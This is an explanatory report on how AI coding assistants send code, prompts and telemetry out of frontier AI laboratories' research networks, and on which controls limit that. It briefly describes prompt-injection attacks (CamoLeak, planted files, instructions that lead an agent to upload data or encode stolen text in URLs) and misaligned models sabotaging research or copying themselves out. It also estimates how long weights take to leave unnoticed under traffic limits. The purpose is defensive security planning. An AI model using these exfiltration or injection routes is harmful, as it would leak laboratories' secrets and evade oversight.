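# AI coding assistants and external model APIs in research environments that hold model weights

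## The research environment, the assistant and the three options

A coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to suggest, write or change code. Most assistants send text from the programmer's machine, including code, to a model on another company's servers, then show or apply the response. For an ordinary software firm, this mainly raises questions about contract terms. It is a harder problem for laboratories that train the most capable AI models, because their researchers work on or close to networks that hold finished models, and security teams design those networks to let very little data out.

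### Weights and the network around them

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and a saved copy of them is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has the file, suitable computers and the model's architecture (the fixed structure that determines how the weights combine) can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

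The usual argument for guarding this file more closely than the laboratory's other secrets comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A thief pays only the running cost. Nobody can undo the theft, and RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Future models may also carry risks to national security, which would give people outside the company a stake in how well it protects them. None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, because guarding one copy achieves nothing once everybody can download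 another.

The network around the weights has roughly three parts. Laptops and office systems handle email, documents and web browsing, and connect to the internet. Researchers write code and run experiments on the research network. The weight enclave is the innermost and most restricted part, where systems read weights directly.

Laboratories disclose little about how they draw these lines. The most detailed public plan is a proposal by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force whose technical track includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. In their design, every job that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights happens inside an enclave: training, fine-tuning, interpretability work on the model's internals, and inference (running a trained model to get answers from it). Only software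 that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and a physical limit on outbound bandwidth caps how fast data can leave, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. A broader research network surrounds the enclaves, links offices and datacentres, and has no connection to any outside network. An ordinary laptop with a browser belongs outside this network, in what the draft calls a Black Zone, an area with no network path to protected information.

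That is a target for 2028 or 2029, and no laboratory meets it today. On a research network with no outside connection, an assistant that calls an outside provider cannot work, so nobody needs a policy on it. Laboratories need a policy for the networks they have in the meantime, where some traffic gets out and someone has to decide which.

### The client and the model

An assistant has two parts, a client and a model. The client is a program on the researcher's machine that gathers material, calls the model and carries out the model's requests. The model is separate and receives and returns text through a network interface, the model API. Vendors often call the client's machinery the "harness". In Anthropic's glossary, for example, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

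Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the client and the model work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line assistant. When a researcher types a request, such as fixing a failing test, the client sends it to the model API with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command shell. The model replies with either a finished answer or a tool call, for example a command that prints a file. If the reply contains a tool call, the client runs the command on the researcher's machine, appends the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, potentially for hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, until a reply contains no tool call.

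The client reads the files and runs the commands that the model's text specifies, so the model never accesses the researcher's files directly. The model's server need not keep anything between calls. Codex resends the conversation with each request, which Bolin explains is partly to suit customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store requests and replies after answering. The client therefore resends a file it read early in a session with each later call, until it condenses the conversation to save space.

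Because only a network interface joins the halves, they can sit in different places, and several arrangements are already on sale:

- The client runs on the researcher's machine and the model runs at the developer's premises or at a cloud company. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists four hosts for the model behind Claude Code: Anthropic itself, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. With Foundry, requests still route to Anthropic's infrastructure, so the company on the invoice is not always the company that processes the text.
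- Both halves run at the vendor. In the web version of Claude Code the client works in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, on a clone of the customer's whole repository.
- Both halves run inside the customer's boundary. The address to which Codex sends its requests is a setting, and Bolin notes that any server which implements the same interface will do. That server could be one in the laboratory's own datacentre.

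Someone who approves a coding assistant because it "runs locally" may be allowing it to continually send source code to an outside provider. Bolin calls Codex CLI a local software agent, and Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code "runs locally". Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to the client. The same Anthropic page says that Claude Code sends data over the network, including all prompts and model outputs. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* is more explicit about a related product for researchers. The customer installs the software on computers it controls, and Anthropic provides the models that the software calls.

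### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub announced Copilot, the first widely known assistant, on 29 June 2021, according to *From FSE 2009 paper to Copilot and beyond*, a short history of the field. It worked only as an advanced form of autocomplete, proposing a line or a whole function for the programmer to accept or reject. Cursor, a code editor with a model built in, followed in 2023 and could edit several files at once. Devin followed in 2024. It was an early agent, meaning an assistant that reads files, runs commands and acts over many steps without a person typing each one. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for testing such systems, Devin raised the best score from 1.96 to 13.86 percent, and by 2025 coding agents routinely completed more than 80 percent of the tasks, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The big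 vendors released or upgraded agents within a week of each other in May 2025, according to TechRadar's *The three generations of AI coding tools* (2025): OpenAI's Codex on 16 May, an agentic release of Copilot on 19 May, Google's Jules on 20 May and an upgrade of Claude Code on 22 May.

The shift from inline assistants to agents matters more for security than the scores. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* contrasts an inline assistant, which sees only the current file, with an agent, which searches the project, opens files that look relevant, edits across files and runs the tests. An agent therefore sends out more text and selects most of it itself.

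There is little documentation of why researchers expect such tools, but some reasons can be guessed. GitHub's *Copilot* post claims more than 20 million developers as users, though this is the vendor's figure and covers all kinds of programmers. Someone hired from a university or a start-up has probably used one of these products daily, and some of the laboratories also make them. Agents are also part of the laboratories' own research plans. Thiergart and colleagues take a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case, cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and reserve confined areas of the research network for experiments that AI models carry out. On that view, even the strictest environment will have agents in it, and the disagreement is over whose model they call and what they can access.

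### Two assets of very different size

The network holds algorithmic insights as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines these insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include improvements to training, cheap methods applied after training, and ways of running a finished model faster or better. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

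A stolen checkpoint gives the thief one working model at once, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models. Such insights are very valuable in aggregate, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some stay valuable for years and others for weeks, and the RAND researchers leave each organisation to decide which to protect.

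The two assets differ most in size. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND's 2024 report treats their size as an advantage for the defender, because copying them takes time and shows up in monitoring. For example, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint over an outbound link capped at one megabyte per second would take about eleven and a half days. A thirty-line function is roughly a kilobyte and would take about a thousandth of a second, so no cap that leaves the network usable will stop it.

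Weights and insights also differ in where they are found. A laboratory can keep weights on a few servers, and even the second of RAND's five security levels for weights keeps them off laptops. Insights turn up in source code, notebooks, design documents, chat logs, abandoned branches and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any organisation can isolate them completely. Access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so the two assets are not wholly separate.

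Assistants expose a laboratory's insights more readily than its weights. An assistant can reach the weights only if its client runs under an account, or on a machine, that can read them, and a laboratory can prevent that by keeping clients out of the enclave. But an assistant encounters insights in its ordinary work, because the code it reads contains them. A policy written only to keep weights in could therefore permit an outside assistant across the entire research network, while its requests carried the laboratory's best ideas out.

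### RAND's attackers and levels

How much of this matters depends on who wants the material. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 report uses the same classes.

| Class | Scale of the operation | Who falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
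| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
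| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL3 can likely thwart an OC3 operation. At SL5 RAND makes a weaker claim, that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 attacks. Since 2026 the scale has had two versions, WSL for weights and ISL for insights, and a laboratory may aim for a different level on each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of WSL4 with ISL2. The requirements for assistants vary a good deal between levels, up to a ban at ISL4 on any assistant that is not local.

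These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the first report, and 20 took part in the workshop and follow-up for the second. The first report describes its feasibility scores as a rough centre of opinion, and notes that the specialists were especially uncertain about attacks specific to AI systems. The scale is useful as a common vocabulary and for judging whether a defence is wildly out of proportion to a given attacker, but it does not give the probability that an assistant will leak.

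The 2026 report also lists 44 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker might obtain insights. One of them, "Autocomplete and code assistant leakage", concerns an assistant inside the organisation that has trained on the full codebase or can search it. Because the assistant has wider permissions than the person using it, its suggestions can reveal sensitive code to a colleague who is not allowed to open the repository. This can happen by accident, or because an attacker has planted material to cause it. The entry does not concern code sent to an outside provider, which fits better under two others, on the services an organisation uses and on vendors with access to its information.

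The two examples under the entry fit it only loosely. CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025, let an attacker extract source code and access keys from private repositories. It relied on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in an outsider's text that it should treat only as data. In a 2021 experiment, planted files in the training data led an autocomplete tool to suggest insecure code. Neither is a documented case of a researcher learning a colleague's secret through a suggestion. That kind of leak is still plausible, and moving the model inside the boundary does nothing to prevent it.

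### Three options, and what an agent can do

A laboratory that has to write a rule has, broadly, three choices, and it can choose differently for different parts of the network.

An organisation that holds model weights can ban assistants, on the research network or everywhere. It can host a model itself, either an open-weight model or its own, and connect the researchers' clients to it. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the model would presumably be in the enclave, since inference needs the weights, and the clients would be outside it on the research network. Or the organisation can let clients call an outside provider through a proxy, its own server that all requests to the model API must pass through, so that it can log them and refuse some.

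The choice among these options determines where the text goes, but not what the client may do on the machine where it runs, and with agents that is often the larger exposure. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can use any command that the user could run from the terminal, including version control and package managers. If a researcher's account can read a checkpoint, push a repository to an outside server or open a connection to the internet, an agent running under that account can do the same unless something restricts it. That traffic does not pass through a proxy for the model API, because a command that uploads a file is not a request to the model. Hosting the model internally does not prevent an upload either, because an instruction planted in a downloaded file could still lead the model to call for one.

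The products have their own safeguards. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the researcher for approval before each file edit and shell command. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. A laboratory that permits agents has to decide whether to rely on either safeguard or to run the client under an account and on a machine that cannot reach the weights or the open internet.

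## Tracing what an assistant sends off the cluster

Suppose a researcher is working on the research network when a test fails in the code that schedules the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). The same file contains thirty unpublished lines that make the laboratory's training runs cheaper. The researcher starts an agent whose model runs at an outside provider and types "fix the failing test". By the end of an ordinary session, the provider has received those thirty lines more than twenty times.

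### What one request contains

The words a user types are a tiny part of the first request. In *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, 0xkato recorded the traffic from OpenAI's Codex after typing the 16-character prompt "Reply with pong." The client sent 42,980 bytes, which 0xkato estimated at roughly 9,435 tokens, with the prompt making up about 25 of them, or 0.3 percent. Codex added the rest: instructions, definitions of the tools that the model may ask for, permissions, descriptions of installed skills, facts about the machine, and the framing of the request. This is one capture of one client, so the size will differ for other products and later versions.

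Bolin explains that each item in the input also has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The standing instructions normally ship with the client, so sending them to the vendor reveals nothing. A laboratory that has added its own tools also sends their names and descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex also looks for guidance files named AGENTS.md, searching from the working directory up to the root of the project. These files often explain how a codebase is organised, which would be as useful to a spy as it is to the model.

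The rest accumulates as the agent works. In the example, the agent sends a directory listing, then the test output, then the file named in the error message. *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants*, by Smith, Roff and Brown, lists the material that people tend to overlook. Its examples concern fishing vessels and nesting sites because it was written for ecologists, but data can leave any codebase by the same routes. The last column below gives examples for an AI laboratory.

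| Part of the request | How it gets there | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Project guidance files | The client loads them at the start | Layout of the codebase, names of internal systems |
| Directory listings and file paths | The agent looks for relevant code | Names of unreleased models and experiments |
| File contents, with comments | The agent opens the file | A technique, and the reason it works |
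| Command output and error messages | The agent runs a test or a script | Loss values, tensor shapes, number of machines |
| Notebooks | The saved file includes earlier output | Results of runs from months ago |
| Conversation so far | The client resends it at every step | All of the above, again |

Smith and colleagues point out that a fitted model in the statistical language R keeps a copy of the data it was fitted to, so unloading the dataset before starting an agent does not remove the data. Checkpoints pose a roughly similar problem because developers often save them with a configuration that gives the number and size of the layers. An agent that prints this configuration while debugging a loading script sends part of the architecture off the cluster, even if it sends no weights.

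Approval prompts catch little of this. Agents often run commands in a language the user does not read well, and Smith and colleagues warn that someone who approves every step may still not realise that a command displays confidential data. A new session can also include material from earlier ones. *XOXO* (2025), a study of attacks on coding assistants, captured the traffic between several assistants and their models. It reports that chat interfaces kept interactions from earlier sessions and added them to new prompts.

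The best-known leak involved people rather than agents. Samsung banned ChatGPT in 2023 after employees put confidential code into it. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) cites the episode as typical of the conflict between usefulness and privacy. The leak consisted of sending the code to OpenAI. Smith and colleagues think another user is generally unlikely to be able to extract a particular piece of data by prompting the model, though the risk is higher if the provider trains on that data. For a laboratory that competes with the provider, or expects a state to attack the provider, the transfer alone may be enough to cause harm.

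### How each step repeats the last

Because the client resends the whole conversation, the total grows with the square of the number of steps, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* points out. If the first request has *b* bytes and every step adds *a* bytes, then *n* requests send

*nb* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

bytes in total. Take 43 kB for the first request, as in 0xkato's capture, and assume that each step adds 4 kB, about a hundred lines of code or output. A session of 30 requests then sends 3.0 MB, although the conversation contains only 159 kB of distinct text. Each piece has travelled 19 times on average, and a file that the client read after the third request has travelled 27 times.

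Two techniques reduce the computation that long conversations require, but neither keeps the text on the cluster. With prompt caching, the provider reuses earlier results, so the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the conversation's length, but the client still sends the full text. Compaction condenses a long history. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex gets the condensed version from a special endpoint of OpenAI's API, so the client first sends the history again.

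Sending a file to a provider 27 times reveals no more than sending it once. The repetition does matter to anyone who monitors traffic, because most of the volume is text that was already sent. It also matters to a researcher who notices that a file should not have gone into the session, because the file will go out with every further request until the client compacts the history or the researcher starts a new session.

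### Traffic outside the model API

Clients also open connections unrelated to the model's answers. The table draws on Anthropic's data-usage documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's configuration guide for Codex.

| Traffic | What it carries | Default | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code metrics, to Anthropic | Latency, reliability and usage patterns; no code or file paths | On with Anthropic's own API, off on the cloud platforms | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
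| Claude Code error reports, to the logging company Sentry | Operational errors | As above | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| Claude Code `/feedback` command | The full conversation, code included; Anthropic keeps it for five years | Available with Anthropic's own API, off on the cloud platforms | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` |
| Claude Code session survey | A rating; if the user then agrees, the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months | On everywhere | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` |
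| Claude Code web-fetch check, to Anthropic | The hostname of a site that the agent wants to open | On everywhere | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |
| Codex metrics, to OpenAI | Anonymous usage data; the name of a tool, never the command | On | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
| Codex event export, to an address the user sets | Events with snippets of command output; prompts if the user allows it | Off | `[otel]` |

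The metrics are the least worrying rows in the table. The feedback command and the survey are more worrying because they let one researcher send a whole session to Anthropic with a keystroke or two. Before uploading a transcript from the survey, Claude Code removes text that looks like a known kind of access key, but it sends source code unchanged. It doesn't ask for a transcript in organisations with zero data retention.

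Before Claude Code opens a web page, it sends the page's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist, whichever company hosts the model. The general setting that disables non-essential traffic does not disable this check. Anthropic mentions no exemption for internal addresses, so an agent that reads an internal wiki may send out a hostname containing a project's code name. If the firewall blocks Anthropic's address, web fetches fail until an administrator allows the address or turns the check off.

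Claude Code contacts a distribution server to install and update itself. This is a smaller flow, but a new version can change what the client sends. From version 2.1.126, for example, metrics are on by default for the cloud platforms when a host platform manages the choice of provider. A traffic capture from an earlier version may therefore not show what the current client sends.

Some assistants also index a repository, processing its files in advance so that the model can find relevant passages quickly. Smith and colleagues list GitHub Copilot's workspace indexing and a similar feature in Positron, a data science editor, among the ways any file in a project folder can leave the cluster. How long the index lasts depends on where it is stored. If a product keeps its index in OpenAI's hosted vector stores (databases for searching text by meaning), the index stays there until somebody deletes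 it, and OpenAI excludes vector stores from zero data retention. Instructions to stay out of certain folders give weak protection because, as Smith and colleagues point out, they are prompts that other text can override. Software restrictions can also fail. Swiss Data Science Center's *Security Best Practices When Using LLM Assistants* describes a reported bug in Cursor that gave the assistant access to every file in a project, including private ones.

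An assistant with web access sends requests to site operators with whom the laboratory has no contract. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) gave several agents a link to a documentation site and counted the requests each made. In all three trials, Claude Code, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode made one request per prompt, Cursor two, Junie three and Cline four. From each request, the site's operator can see that someone at a particular IP address is reading a particular page. If an organisation is working on something unannounced, a pattern of these requests can give outsiders clues about it. An attacker who controls the agent's instructions can also have it put stolen text into the web address it requests.

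Many clients also connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to services such as an issue tracker or a database. If an outside company runs the server, it receives whatever the model puts in its queries. OpenAI treats remote MCP servers as third parties subject to their own retention policies, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the company's MCP connector from zero data retention. A contract with the model provider therefore covers only one of the several destinations to which a busy agent may send data.

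The programs an agent runs also send their own traffic. GitHub's command-line tool sends usage data to GitHub unless the user opts out, and the opt-out does not cover third-party extensions. Uploads are a more serious risk. Smith and colleagues recall that approved users of UK Biobank, a large store of British health records, accidentally published participants' data on GitHub along with their code. An agent that manages a repository can make the same mistake faster than a person.

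### What the provider keeps

The request travels to the provider under TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. The provider decrypts it on arrival, and the text is readable on another company's computers while the model works on it. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* lists the steps at OpenAI. The API holds the request in memory, checks its format and sender, applies rate limits, converts the conversation into tokens, passes them to the machines that run the model, and starts safety checks. OpenAI also uses the network company Cloudflare to ensure that requests to its American and European regional addresses are decrypted within the region, which adds another company to the request's path.

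What remains afterwards depends on the contract. The table gives the position for business customers in the second half of 2026.

| | OpenAI, API | Anthropic, commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' text | No, unless the customer opts in | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Ordinary retention | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; stored responses for at least 30 days unless the client turns storage off | 30 days |
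| Zero data retention | On approval, for an organisation or a project | On approval, separately for each organisation |
| Features that it leaves out | Uploaded files, batches, vector stores, stored conversations | Uploaded files, batches, code execution on Anthropic's servers, the MCP connector |
| What the provider may keep anyway | Images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material; encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours | Flagged sessions for up to two years; the results of safety classifiers |

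These terms apply only to traffic sent through the laboratory's own account. Anthropic trains on data from its consumer plans, including Claude Code data, when the user's setting allows it, and keeps that data for five years. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that a session is not covered if the developer signs in with a personal account or another organisation's key. An administrator can use a managed setting to force logins into the laboratory's organisation. Without that setting, or a proxy that supplies the credentials, researchers can accidentally send data outside the negotiated terms.

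Approval for zero data retention does not guarantee that it covers every request. At OpenAI, the control can be off for one project and on for the rest of the organisation. Anthropic's API returns no error when a request uses a feature excluded from zero data retention, and the ordinary retention for that feature applies. Anthropic's enterprise version of Claude Code blocks these features at the server. A laboratory that uses plain API keys has to block them itself.

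The exception for flagged sessions matters more to an AI laboratory than to most customers. Anthropic keeps classifier results even under a zero-retention agreement, and it may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities write code and prompts about malware or pathogens, which automated classifiers may well flag, so a laboratory's most sensitive research could be the most likely to be stored outside it.

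Courts can override any of these terms, even for customers who are not part of the lawsuit. AL-Maamari found that court-ordered retention at OpenAI contradicted what the company had told users about deleting their data. OpenAI's current terms allow it to keep logs beyond 30 days where the law requires, and Anthropic makes the same exception to zero data retention.

Claude Code also saves plain-text transcripts on the researcher's machine, for 30 days by default, so that a session can resume. On a cluster with shared home directories, a colleague without access to a repository might read parts of it in someone else's transcripts. Anthropic offers enterprise customers a compliance monitoring interface, and local transcripts available through it are kept for six years unless the organisation sets a shorter period. Sessions under zero data retention do not appear there.

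AL-Maamari's outside comparison of providers is useful mainly as a baseline. He scored five assistants on 14 criteria using documents from mid-2025, and a legal expert and a data protection officer set the weights. Out of 100, Google Gemini scored 89.25, Anthropic's Claude 81.88, GitHub Copilot 78.75, Amazon Q Developer 72.38 and OpenAI's models 68. He did not test the products, so the scores measure what the companies promised. Several criteria, such as a public model card, matter little to a laboratory worried about exposing its training methods.

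His finding that four of the five assistants left it to the user to keep secrets out of prompts still bears on the example. Automatic filters would help with passwords and access keys, which have recognisable forms, but the Swiss Data Science Center notes that they do worse with proprietary logic. A filter can't easily tell whether thirty lines of a learning-rate schedule are valuable.

### Retention and the strongest models

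The ranking is also out of date, because the providers have since changed how they treat their most capable models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with what it calls covered models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the stored text stays with the cloud company.

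As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Other Claude models remain available with zero retention. OpenAI, last on the 2025 scorecard, took the opposite course in August, committing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention available for its strongest models. It paired this with Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across stored conversations and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI still reserves the right to declare a model ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after written notice.

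Anthropic has since moved closer to that position. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, published by Bloomberg, reports that customers of the covered models may now keep the 30 days of text in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored text periodically. Alerts sent to the customer include details of the conversation, but Anthropic receives only an alert and has no access to the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes the system as a public beta that does not yet support Microsoft's platform. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement, says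 that offer ends on Amazon's services on 31 December 2026.

With customer-held storage, the provider no longer holds a month of prompts, but the laboratory now has a single store, in Amazon's or Google's cloud, of everything its researchers have shown the assistant. That store needs at least as much protection as the source code. The terms also vary by model and have changed several times since June, so a laboratory that requires zero data retention needs to check them whenever a new model appears in the client's menu.

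None of these arrangements hides the text while the model processes it. Metz reports that OpenAI is running early tests of private inference, which would hide it. Until something like that is available, zero data retention protects a laboratory against a later theft or court order at the provider, but much less against an intruder who is already in the provider's systems when the request arrives.

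### How much leaves in a day, and what a limit can catch

Laboratories often monitor or cap outgoing data, so it helps to estimate how much an assistant adds. This estimate assumes 200 researchers, each making 2,000 requests a day of 25,000 input tokens, at four bytes a token. That is heavy use, with each researcher sending a request every 14 seconds through an eight-hour day, which probably means running several agents at once. The request size matches the 30-request session above, which averaged about 100 kB per request. Four bytes a token is slightly low, since 0xkato's capture works out to 4.6.

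That gives 400,000 requests of 100 kB, or 40 GB a day. If every request included the 43 kB that Codex sent with the prompt "Reply with pong.", about 17 GB of the total would be text the client added.

A checkpoint of a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 1 TB. It equals 25 days of this traffic. At a tenth of the assumed usage it equals 250 days, and a thief who compresses the weights to half a byte each halves either figure. The comparison suggests how slowly weights could leave in the shadow of the assistant:

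| Extra traffic that goes unnoticed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| As much again as all 200 researchers send (40 GB a day) | 25 days |
| A tenth of the total (4 GB a day) | 250 days |
| As much again as one researcher sends (200 MB a day) | Nearly 14 years |

RAND assumes that its OC4 attackers, a well-resourced state operation, have about a year. A limit on only the total amount of data sent would need to be fairly tight to stop them, since sending a tenth more than usual would still get the checkpoint out in that time. A per-account limit, enforced at a proxy, works far better unless the attacker controls many accounts.

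Assistant traffic can exceed the kind of bandwidth cap that protects an enclave. Sending 40 GB over an eight-hour day takes 1.4 MB per second, more than a link capped at one megabyte per second can carry. A laboratory that puts the assistant and the enclave behind one limit has to raise it for the assistant, which also allows weights to leave faster. It can avoid this by capping the enclave's own link and keeping assistant clients outside the enclave, so that researchers' traffic does not count against that cap.

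Volume limits don't protect the thirty lines, which at two kilobytes or less are at most 2 percent of a single request and about a twenty-millionth of the day's traffic. Even the whole repository, at a million lines of 40 bytes each, is 40 MB, a fifth of what one researcher's clients send on an ordinary day. Protecting insights therefore depends on which files the client can read and where its requests go.

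At the same rate, a provider that keeps data for the ordinary 30 days would hold 1.2 TB of the laboratory's text. Most of it is repetition, and if text repeats 19-fold, as in the example session, the distinct part is a little over 60 GB. That would still contain much of what 200 researchers had worked on for a month, and someone could copy it from the provider's servers without sending any traffic across the laboratory's own network.

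## Deciding which parts of the environment may have an assistant

For each zone of its network, a laboratory has to decide whether assistants may run there and whether they may send requests outside the network. These decisions determine whether it bans assistants in that zone, hosts a model internally or uses an outside provider. They should depend on what a thief could find in the zone and which attackers the laboratory wants to stop.

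Two public documents contain enough detail to work from. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes a single environment meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defines five levels of protection for insights, most of which an ordinary company could reach.

### A standard for the strongest attackers

The SL5 network that Thiergart and colleagues describe is cut off from every outside network and covers model development, training and internal use of the finished models. It can connect several sites over encrypted links, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. No request can reach an outside provider, so a contract for zero data retention makes no difference there.

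Whether an assistant may run depends on the part of the network. The drafters prohibit interactive coding environments in the weight enclaves, where machines run only programs on an approved list of tested and signed code. An agent cannot work under this rule, even if its model runs on site, because it has to run each new command soon after writing it. The model can still be in the enclave, because the laboratory can test and sign the software that runs it like any other program.

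Outside the enclaves, the document allows code that has not passed full human review, so that researchers can try things quickly. Experiments written by AI models run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Laboratories also apply the approved-list principle to software outside these machines, but weigh it against the speed of development.

The draft has no control specifically for coding assistants, so the rule for them has to come from its general controls. A laboratory would approve the client as it approves any other program, and would run an agent's commands in a confined machine.

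On a network built to this design, the researcher with the failing learning-rate test could have an internal agent edit the schedule and rerun the test as often as needed, using a small model in a confined machine. To try the change on the protected weights, the researcher would have to submit the code for testing and signing, and resubmit it after every correction.

That delay would most affect people who run quick trials on the weights every day. Interpretability researchers, for example, often write many short scripts to see what happens inside a model, and the drafters place their work in the enclave. Some of this exploration could move to lower-risk models, which can stay outside, though findings from a weaker model may not hold for the strongest one.

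### Text that comes in

Assistants also read outside material, such as software packages, documentation and other people's code. The drafters require laboratories to hold all external data in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until automated screening clears it. The screening covers anything a model might take as input, including prompts, code, configuration files and training data. Material that fails goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample large enough to check that the detector works.

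An agent on such a network could not install a package or open a web page by itself. The laboratory would have to import packages and documentation in advance, along with each new version of the client. This would at least prevent silent updates that can change what the client sends.

The screening is meant to catch planted content, including text that attackers write to mislead models that review code. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against the sophisticated attackers their standard addresses, and they list reliable detection as an open question. An agent inside the network may therefore still read a hostile instruction and follow it. Without an outside connection, it would have no easy way to send code to the attacker, but it could still insert a flaw into the training software.

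### What version 0.1 leaves out

The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and the drafters intend later versions to map it to existing government baselines for sensitive systems. SL5 may still have requirements for everyday matters that the draft omits, such as how long to keep an assistant's logs.

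The drafters also count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat, and they argue that defences against states also address much of it. That seems right for a model trying to escape, but less obviously so for an agent that already has permission to edit the training code.

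Most importantly for a laboratory writing its rules today, the draft assumes a single class of attacker, RAND's OC5, and has no less strict version for a company worried mainly about criminals or industrial spies. The acknowledgments include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being named does not imply endorsement, so the document does not show what either company will do.

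According to the SL5 Task Force's project web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the present course automated AI research will probably arrive before any laboratory reaches SL5. If so, capable agents will work for years on laboratory networks with weaker protection than the draft describes.

### RAND's levels for insights

RAND's insight levels are more useful for that period, because a laboratory can choose a level to suit the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would probably take if an organisation wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. They warn against using the levels as a compliance checklist.

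| Level | Who can read the code | Compartments | Measures that would affect an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who can log in | None | Internal test models stay off the public internet |
| ISL2 | Teams with a need for it, through role-based permissions | Informal, at managers' discretion | No sensitive insights over channels the laboratory does not control; browser extensions only from an approved list |
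| ISL3 | People on each compartment's authorisation list, which the login system enforces | Formal, with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements | Labels on files that can limit which programs read them; software that watches for insights leaving; outside repositories copied only into a separate environment |
| ISL4 | For the most sensitive material, at least two people acting together | Separate encryption keys for each | No outside assistants for developers working with sensitive insights |
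| ISL5 | Staff who work in a single compartment, on approved premises | Separate sites, staff and suppliers | No network connection to the outside for the most protected insights |

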